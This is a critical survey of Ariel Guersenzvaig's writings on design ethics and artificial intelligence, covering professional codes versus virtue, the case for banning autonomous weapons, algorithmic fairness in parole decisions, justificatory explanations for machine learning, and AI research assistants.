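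This is the weakest point in his position. The shopper gets the same button whether Taylor is thoughtful or thoughtless. The code would at least have forbidden her to make the covert version, and it would also have applied to a designer with no virtues.

A reviewer in the philosophy journal *Metaphilosophy* focused his criticism on the case. He objected that Guersenzvaig never argues that true moral dilemmas exist, and that believing in them seems to help Taylor give in when she should be looking harder for a justified course of action. Guersenzvaig saw integrity in her decision, but the reviewer saw weakness and thought that making a habit of it would be irresponsible. The criticism seems fair. A designer with rent to pay may have good reasons to build the button, but they are excuses or hard necessities, and "integrity" is too generous a word for acting on them.

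### Employers and markets

Taylor's situation is common, so critics doubt that virtue can do much against an employer. MacIntyre himself saw that practices need institutions to support them, and that institutions have to pursue money and status, which can corrupt the practice. Guersenzvaig addresses the objection in the book, rejecting the idea that market forces make responsibility practically impossible. The interview with Hallimäe shows what he would expect from a designer in Taylor's position.

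His example there is a bank that closes branches and moves its customers online. Older people in Spain who used to manage their own accounts now have to ask their children or grandchildren for help. He calls it "highly unethical" to make a capable person dependent like this. A professional service designer would ask the bank which capabilities the new service supports and what each group gains. She might then decline the job, as other designers refuse to work on guns or gambling advertisements. He doesn't demand this of everyone. "I don't think every designer should be Don Quixote," he says, and asks only that designers stop being thoughtless.

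That advice is humane, but it won't keep the branches open, because the bank can hire another designer if one declines. Guersenzvaig seems to know this, since he also favours regulation. He points to existing product liability rules, such as those on materials in children's toys, and to aviation, where accountability rules help when so many people work on a project that it's hard to tell who was at fault. He finds it paradoxical that removing asbestos requires a certificate while writing a program for harassing people doesn't. Still, he thinks mandatory licences for designers are "possibly not" the way to go.

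Codes are also hard to enforce without licences. The Council offers its code as guidance and leaves enforcement to its member organisations, which can discipline only their own members. Eight of the fourteen codes in Buwert's sample required designers to submit to disciplinary action, but an expelled designer can keep working, since anyone may call themselves a designer. Much of the case for enforceable codes therefore depends on a licensing system that design doesn't have.

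The two sides are closer than they appear. The Council wants designers to share a "professional ethos" and presents the code as a way of communicating it, so the Council also thinks that a list of clauses isn't enough. Guersenzvaig needs something firmer than character for designers whose employers don't care about their character. A sensible arrangement would use codes and laws to prohibit the clear cases, like the covert button, and rely on judgement for the rest. The dispute would then be about how many cases are clear, and there are probably more than Guersenzvaig allows.

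Evidence about what designers do would help. Öz, Dindler and Lindberg (2025), in *The Turn to Practice in Design Ethics*, reviewed research on how designers deal with ethical questions in their daily work. They found a shift from fixed, abstract frameworks towards ethics that develops within design and that people can cultivate together. This is close to Guersenzvaig's view, but "practice" in their review mostly means everyday work, including manipulation. For MacIntyre, a practice has standards by which some of that work counts as bad. Studies of daily work can show that codes miss a lot, but to show that designers trained in Guersenzvaig's way treat users better, a study would have to compare them with designers who had only a code.

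### Reception and later work

*Choice*, a review journal for academic libraries, rated *The Goods of Design* "Essential", and its reviewer called the book a "much-needed examination". *Choice* then put it on its list of Outstanding Academic Titles for 2022.

The *Metaphilosophy* reviewer was also favourable on the whole. He found the book timely and unusually readable, and recommended all of it except chapter 9, which contains the Taylor case. But he wouldn't set it for beginners in philosophy, because Guersenzvaig covers the competing theories too briefly for them to weigh. He also wanted more about the goods of designing products that can be manufactured and released on schedule, which is a large part of many designers' work.

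Guersenzvaig was still discussing the book in February 2025, when he spoke on SOUR's podcast about designers' responsibilities and his research on technology. This seems to be his latest public statement on design ethics.

His most substantial later work on the subject is issue 40 of *Temes de Disseny* (2024), which he edited with Ventura and Bori Fehér, a specialist in social design at Moholy-Nagy University in Budapest. It contains an editorial and nine other contributions. In one, Buwert and Matt Sinclair propose thought experiments as a way for designers to learn to "think ethics" instead of "knowing" it. In another, Lluís Sallés Diego argues that designers have become apolitical and should take sides against the harm that neoliberalism does to society and the environment.

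In their editorial, Fehér, Ventura and Guersenzvaig repeat the book's claim about capabilities, which they prefer to the vaguer aim of serving the "common good". They add, as a practical reason, that philosophers can criticise the market from outside, but designers have to change their field while earning a living in it, which a focus on capabilities lets them do.

The editors go further than the book's formula on who decides. They distinguish being consulted from "having a say", which means the people affected help to define the project and share authorship of the result. It matters who sets the agenda, who is invited, which solutions are open for discussion and what resources are available. They also warn that companies can take ideas from a community in the name of participation and keep the profit.

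This partly answers a charge of paternalism that Guersenzvaig also discusses in the book, since a designer who decides what will help others flourish can easily get it wrong. In the bank's case, older customers would help decide what the service should be, instead of relying on a designer to imagine their difficulties.

It also makes the designer's role harder to define. The editors want communities to lead projects, with designers as mediators and interpreters, but they also cite Nassim Parvin's warning that designers who become mere facilitators are less accountable for the results. If the older customers and the bank's other customers want different things, somebody still has to choose. The editors expect disagreement and would rather work through it than force a consensus, but they don't say how much weight the designer's judgement should carry if the disagreement persists.

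## Writings on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons

In early 2018 Guersenzvaig published two papers on judgements that machines couldn't yet make. In one he argued that an autonomous weapon can't reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and in the other he and Casacuberta argued that an algorithm can't tell a fair decision from an unfair one. Both arguments depend on the technology of the time, which has since improved a great deal. His later papers depend on it less because they are mostly about who should decide what words like "health" and "relevant" mean.

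### The case for a ban on autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous weapon systems*, Guersenzvaig (2018) called for a ban on these weapons before armies deploy them. He started from just war theory, the branch of ethics that deals with when a war is permissible and how to fight it. Its traditional rules of conduct require soldiers to distinguish enemy combatants from everyone else (the principle of discrimination), to keep harm in proportion to the gain, and to do no more harm than is militarily necessary. The law of war puts these principles into treaties. In his view, a weapon that can't discriminate is therefore both illegal and wrong.

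Guersenzvaig relied on the roboticist Noel Sharkey for the claim that machines can't discriminate. Sharkey had given three reasons in 2012. A machine's sensors might detect that something is human, but not much more. A programmer would need a definition of "civilian" precise enough to write as code, and no such definition exists. Even with good sensors, the machine would lack awareness of context. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender, and telling which often depends on what is going on around him.

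Guersenzvaig acknowledged that the first two reasons had weakened somewhat, since software could already tell a uniformed soldier from a civilian in a photograph. But he expected enemies to take off their uniforms, which would put civilians at greater risk. He thought the third reason still held, because Facebook's software could label the objects in a picture but couldn't infer that a sausage pizza isn't vegetarian.

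His argument for a ban is partly rule-utilitarian. Rule utilitarians favor the general rules that would have the best consequences if people followed them. If machines are worse than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, more civilians will die under a rule that permits the machines than under one that forbids them. His argument is also precautionary, because nobody had shown that machines could match soldiers, and finding out in combat would kill civilians.

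### Tanks in the desert

The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher had offered a counterexample in 2013. If an army sends an autonomous weapon against a tank formation in a remote desert with no civilians, the weapon's inability to recognise civilians endangers nobody. Using the same weapon on a road with both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful. They concluded that this inability makes some uses of the weapon illegal, but not the weapon itself.

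Guersenzvaig accepts the distinction between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of a weapon. A biological weapon is unlawful in itself because the disease can spread to civilians, while an AK-47 is a lawful weapon that people can use unlawfully. But he argues that autonomous weapons are made to roam in search of targets and that, because battles move, nobody can guarantee in advance that an area will stay free of civilians.

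This reply works well for a weapon that wanders for days, but it is much weaker for one that shuts itself off after ten minutes or at the edge of a small area. His definition also covers more than roaming weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that a broad definition includes missiles that home in on radar, some systems that defend a fixed point and many loitering munitions, and that increasingly autonomous systems are already widely used in Ukraine. Guersenzvaig seems to have had only roaming, offensive weapons in mind, in which case the ban needs a narrower definition than his.

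It may be better to restrict autonomous weapons by type of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) finds compliance with the law especially difficult in attacks on people, because a person's status can change shortly before a strike. It also sees problems with objects that are military targets only because of their current use, such as a house that fighters have occupied. A tank is a much easier case. A ban on autonomous attacks on people would accept Schmitt and Thurnher's point about the desert and still cover most of what worries Guersenzvaig.

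When Guersenzvaig wrote, governments had already discussed autonomous weapons at several UN meetings of experts in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

### What if machines learn to discriminate?

Guersenzvaig based his argument on what "today's technology" could do, and part of that is now out of date. Current AI models can recognize that a sausage pizza isn't vegetarian, and they can often say what is happening in a street scene as well as list what is in it. This doesn't show that a weapon could identify fighters in a war, with a poor view, little time and an enemy trying to fool it. But critics can no longer simply assume that AI lacks contextual understanding.

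If machines could distinguish civilians from combatants as well as soldiers do, the rule-utilitarian argument would no longer support a ban. If they did it better, the argument would support using them, since a ban would then lead to more civilian deaths. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* says that supporters of a ban mostly don't acknowledge such moral gains, and credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin with the best case for them.

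Guersenzvaig acknowledges that autonomous weapons might become better at discriminating between targets, but he says this wouldn't be enough. The target might also have to pose a real threat, for example, or the killing might have to bring a proportionate advantage. Citing the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, he also mentions the objection that nobody should hand the decision to kill to a machine, because a machine can't have a relationship of respect with the person it kills. This is an objection of principle, so better sensors wouldn't answer it. He doesn't develop it, but he hopes that a ban or a moratorium would give people time to discuss it.

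So his arguments support only a moratorium until machines are good enough, and he doesn't say how anyone would establish that they are. Matching the average soldier in trials might not be enough, because a software fault, unlike one soldier's bad judgement, is repeated in every copy of the weapon.

### The charge of a double standard

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objects that philosophers are much harder on autonomous weapons than on self-driving cars. Cars also have to respond to context, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, drivers who break the rules, and pedestrians where they shouldn't be. Cars will sometimes kill people too, and it is just as unclear who would be responsible. Yet philosophers treat these as problems to solve for cars and as grounds for banning the weapons. Dombrovszki concludes that we should accept both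 technologies or reject both, unless somebody finds a morally relevant difference.

This charge is hard to make against Guersenzvaig, who wrote in the same article that self-driving cars needed a lot of improvement and that war is far more complex than city traffic. Traffic also differs from war in that people on a road usually want drivers to see them. Dombrovszki grants that enemies hide and disguise themselves, but says this doesn't matter here because everyone has an interest in a clear line between combatants and civilians. That is hard to reconcile with the guerrillas he mentions himself, who fight without uniforms.

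Evidence is also easier to get for driverless cars than for autonomous weapons. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary city traffic, and regulators can count the crashes. A weapon's wrongful killings are harder to count, because the army that used it controls much of the information and the two sides may disagree about who the dead were.

Dombrovszki argues better against objections of principle. He discusses a thought experiment by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser about a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule of war but is unmoved by the people he kills. They argue that anyone who objects to sending him to war should also object to autonomous weapons. Dombrovszki replies that responsibility in an army lies with commanders, so it may be enough for them to act with the right intentions. This challenges the appeal to respect, which Guersenzvaig would have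 to defend at some length if the technical argument failed. As a virtue ethicist, he could probably have used the sociopath case, but he doesn't discuss it.

### Fair decisions and parole

The other 2018 paper, *Using Dreyfus’ legacy to understand justice in algorithm-based processes*, uses as its main example COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig (2018) cite an investigation which found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black people as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white people, 45% against 24%. They attribute this to the data, in which Black prisoners are overrepresented, and say that the program uses race as a shortcut. COMPAS doesn't ask about race, so any such shortcut must rely on answers that are correlated with race, such as previous arrests.

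They use Hubert Dreyfus's account of skill, which Guersenzvaig had already applied to designers, to explain what the program lacks. Dreyfus thought moral skill develops like other skills. A beginner never lies, because a rule forbids it, while an expert sees whether the situation calls for telling the truth. A program made only of rules can't get past the beginner's level. A program that learns patterns from past cases doesn't have that problem, but it repeats whatever injustice the cases contain.

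Both programs lack the ability to reframe a problem. A parole case is first presented as a prediction of how likely a man is to reoffend, given his record. A fair judge may feel that something is wrong with the answer. She knows how poverty and discrimination work, so she may see the record partly as evidence of where the police were looking, which changes the problem she has to solve. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig argue that a program would need this kind of background knowledge and a grasp of the difference between how things are and how they should be, which it can't learn from past examples. They suggest that it might also need artificial emotions to sense that something is wrong in the first place.

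Relying on that sense is difficult because fairness can mean different things. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 prisoners in one group would reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A program flags 70% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 70% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. The program treats the groups equally on both measures, but it wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people in the first group who would not reoffend (30%), and only 60 of 800 in the second (7.5%). A feeling of unfairness might draw attention to this gap, but somebody still has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

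Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig would presumably ask why the two groups differ and what parole is for. Those are good questions, but they seem better suited to a legislature than to a program assessing one prisoner's file.

They didn't expect an artificial expert in ethics soon, but they saw no reason it was impossible. Until then, they wanted committees of computer scientists, ethicists and ordinary citizens to examine algorithms, with full access to the code and training examples. Language models have since weakened the contrast they drew between rules and narrow pattern matching. A current model has learned from an enormous range of writing, including writing about poverty and discrimination, and can suggest several ways to frame a parole case when asked. Past examples have therefore taught it more than the paper led readers to expect. This doesn't show whether it would notice an injustice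 nobody had asked about, or judge similar cases alike. The argument for the committees holds either way, because people with power over prisoners should be open to inspection however capable their software is.

### Asking developers what they mean

Most research on explaining AI tries to show how a system reached a result. In *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*, Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández (2022) want the development team to explain itself too, in a short document called a "justificatory explanation". It sets out how the team understands the key concepts behind the project, how this understanding shaped its decisions, and why it thinks those decisions were justified.

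Their example is an app that tracks snoring to warn people about health risks. If the team thinks of health as the body functioning within a normal range, it will compare the user's snoring and pauses in breathing with those of healthy people, and perhaps record age and weight. If it thinks of health as being able to live well, the user's housing, diet and neighbourhood may matter more than the snoring. The second idea covers more of the causes of illness, but it requires more sensitive data and is harder to quantify. Someone reading the code couldn't tell which idea the team had in mind, or whether it had considered the other.

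The proposal looks most useful for another of their examples, a camera system meant to keep public places safe by predicting criminal intentions from people's faces and how they walk. The team would have to write down how a person's walk relates to crime. An outsider could then reject the project for its bad theory before anyone measured its error rates.

They set a low bar for the document. A reader must be able to follow the team's reasons but doesn't have to agree with them. They admit that people often make up reasons afterwards, but reply that others can still judge whether those reasons are good. That is true, but an auditor also wants to know whether the document describes the actual project. This is harder to tell now that a language model can write a fluent account of health for almost any app. The document would be more useful if the auditor could check it against records of what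 the team decided at the time.

They end with the objection that developers have no training in philosophy. They answer that they only ask developers to "externalise concepts they must already possess". This answer is a little hasty, because Guersenzvaig argued in his thesis that much of what experts know is tacit, and that explaining a decision is a separate skill from making it. The authors do suggest that teams may need help from philosophers and social scientists, which is probably right for a hospital system but demanding for a snoring app. Their cases are imaginary, so they can't show how a real team would cope. *Justificatory explanations* (Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta, 2023) is a later, short version for readers in public health.

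### Can data define health?

The snoring app led to the more general question of whether enough data could settle what health is without relying on anyone's values. Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta took up this question in a 2022 essay, *La quimera de la objetividad algorítmica* ("The chimera of algorithmic objectivity"). The two also wrote for a 2023 section on data and objectivity in the Spanish philosophy journal *Daimon*. Guersenzvaig pursued the question alone in *Machine Learning and the End of Theory*, written for a conference in Berlin, and gave his fullest answer in a 2024 journal article.

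The view he opposes there combines two ideas. The first is the philosopher Christopher Boorse's definition of health as statistically normal functioning, and of disease as an internal state that pushes some function below what is typical for the species. Boorse considers health and disease biological facts, like an animal's weight. Critics reply that his definition still depends on value judgments, for instance in the choice of whom to compare a patient with. The second is Chris Anderson's 2008 claim that with enough data scientists could do without theories and just follow the correlations. Guersenzvaig asks whether Anderson's method could be used to defend Boorse's definition against its critics.

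Guersenzvaig thinks a machine learning system couldn't work out what "healthy" means on its own. In supervised learning, the system learns to reproduce labels that people have given to examples. It needs patients whom somebody has already labelled as healthy, so the definition is circular. In unsupervised learning, the system sorts unlabelled patients into groups by similarity. But nothing in the groups shows which one is healthy, or whether they have to do with health at all, so somebody needs a theory to interpret them.

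This seems right about definitions but shows less about measurements. A defender of Boorse could say that people's interests explain why doctors measure blood pressure without making the reading any less factual. AI's success in science since Anderson's essay does little to change the point about definitions. AlphaFold, which Guersenzvaig mentions, predicts protein shapes very well, but scientists can check its predictions against shapes found by experiment, and nobody can check a definition of health that way. He concludes that neither AI systems nor the companies behind them should have the last word on such concepts, and that the public should keep arguing about them.

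### Research assistants and the values of science

In *AI research assistants, intrinsic values, and the science we want*, Guersenzvaig and Sánchez-Monedero (2024) discuss tools such as Elicit, which finds and summarises papers relevant to a question. They compare two kinds of science to intensive and extensive farming. They accept that these tools suit intensive science, which aims for as many papers and citations as possible, but think the tools are of limited use for extensive science, which aims for depth.

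Their reason is that a literature review is valuable in itself as well as useful. A researcher who decides which sources matter is working out her own view and taking her place in a tradition. "Relevant" always means relevant to someone, so having a machine choose the sources for her takes away part of the thinking. They don't object to software that formats references or checks grammar.

Their claims about the tools' quality have become outdated faster than their other claims. In an informal test, they asked the tools about emotion recognition and got only computer science papers, none from psychology or anthropology. They found Elicit no better than Google Scholar. A year or two later, Eren and Perez (2025), in *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, described AI systems that find links across disciplines, generate hypotheses, and design and carry out experiments. A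 tool that directs computer scientists to work in anthropology contributes to extensive science.

Guersenzvaig and Sánchez-Monedero had allowed for better results and said their argument didn't depend on them. It rests on how much weight the researcher's own development should have. A philosopher who lets a machine do her reading may well lose most of the point of her work. A patient waiting for a treatment cares much more about whether the research succeeds than about how the researcher develops, and would be right to want it automated if that made it faster and no less reliable. They say little about people in the patient's position. Their question of whether it makes sense to automate hypotheses and experiments was still fairly speculative when they wrote, and is now a practical one for many laboratories.

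Guersenzvaig has made few known statements on AI since then, mainly on the SOUR podcast and in the paper on creativity with Casacuberta, both from 2025. He has no known dated public remarks on AI from 2026, so it is unclear whether the progress of the last two years has changed his mind about what machines can judge.
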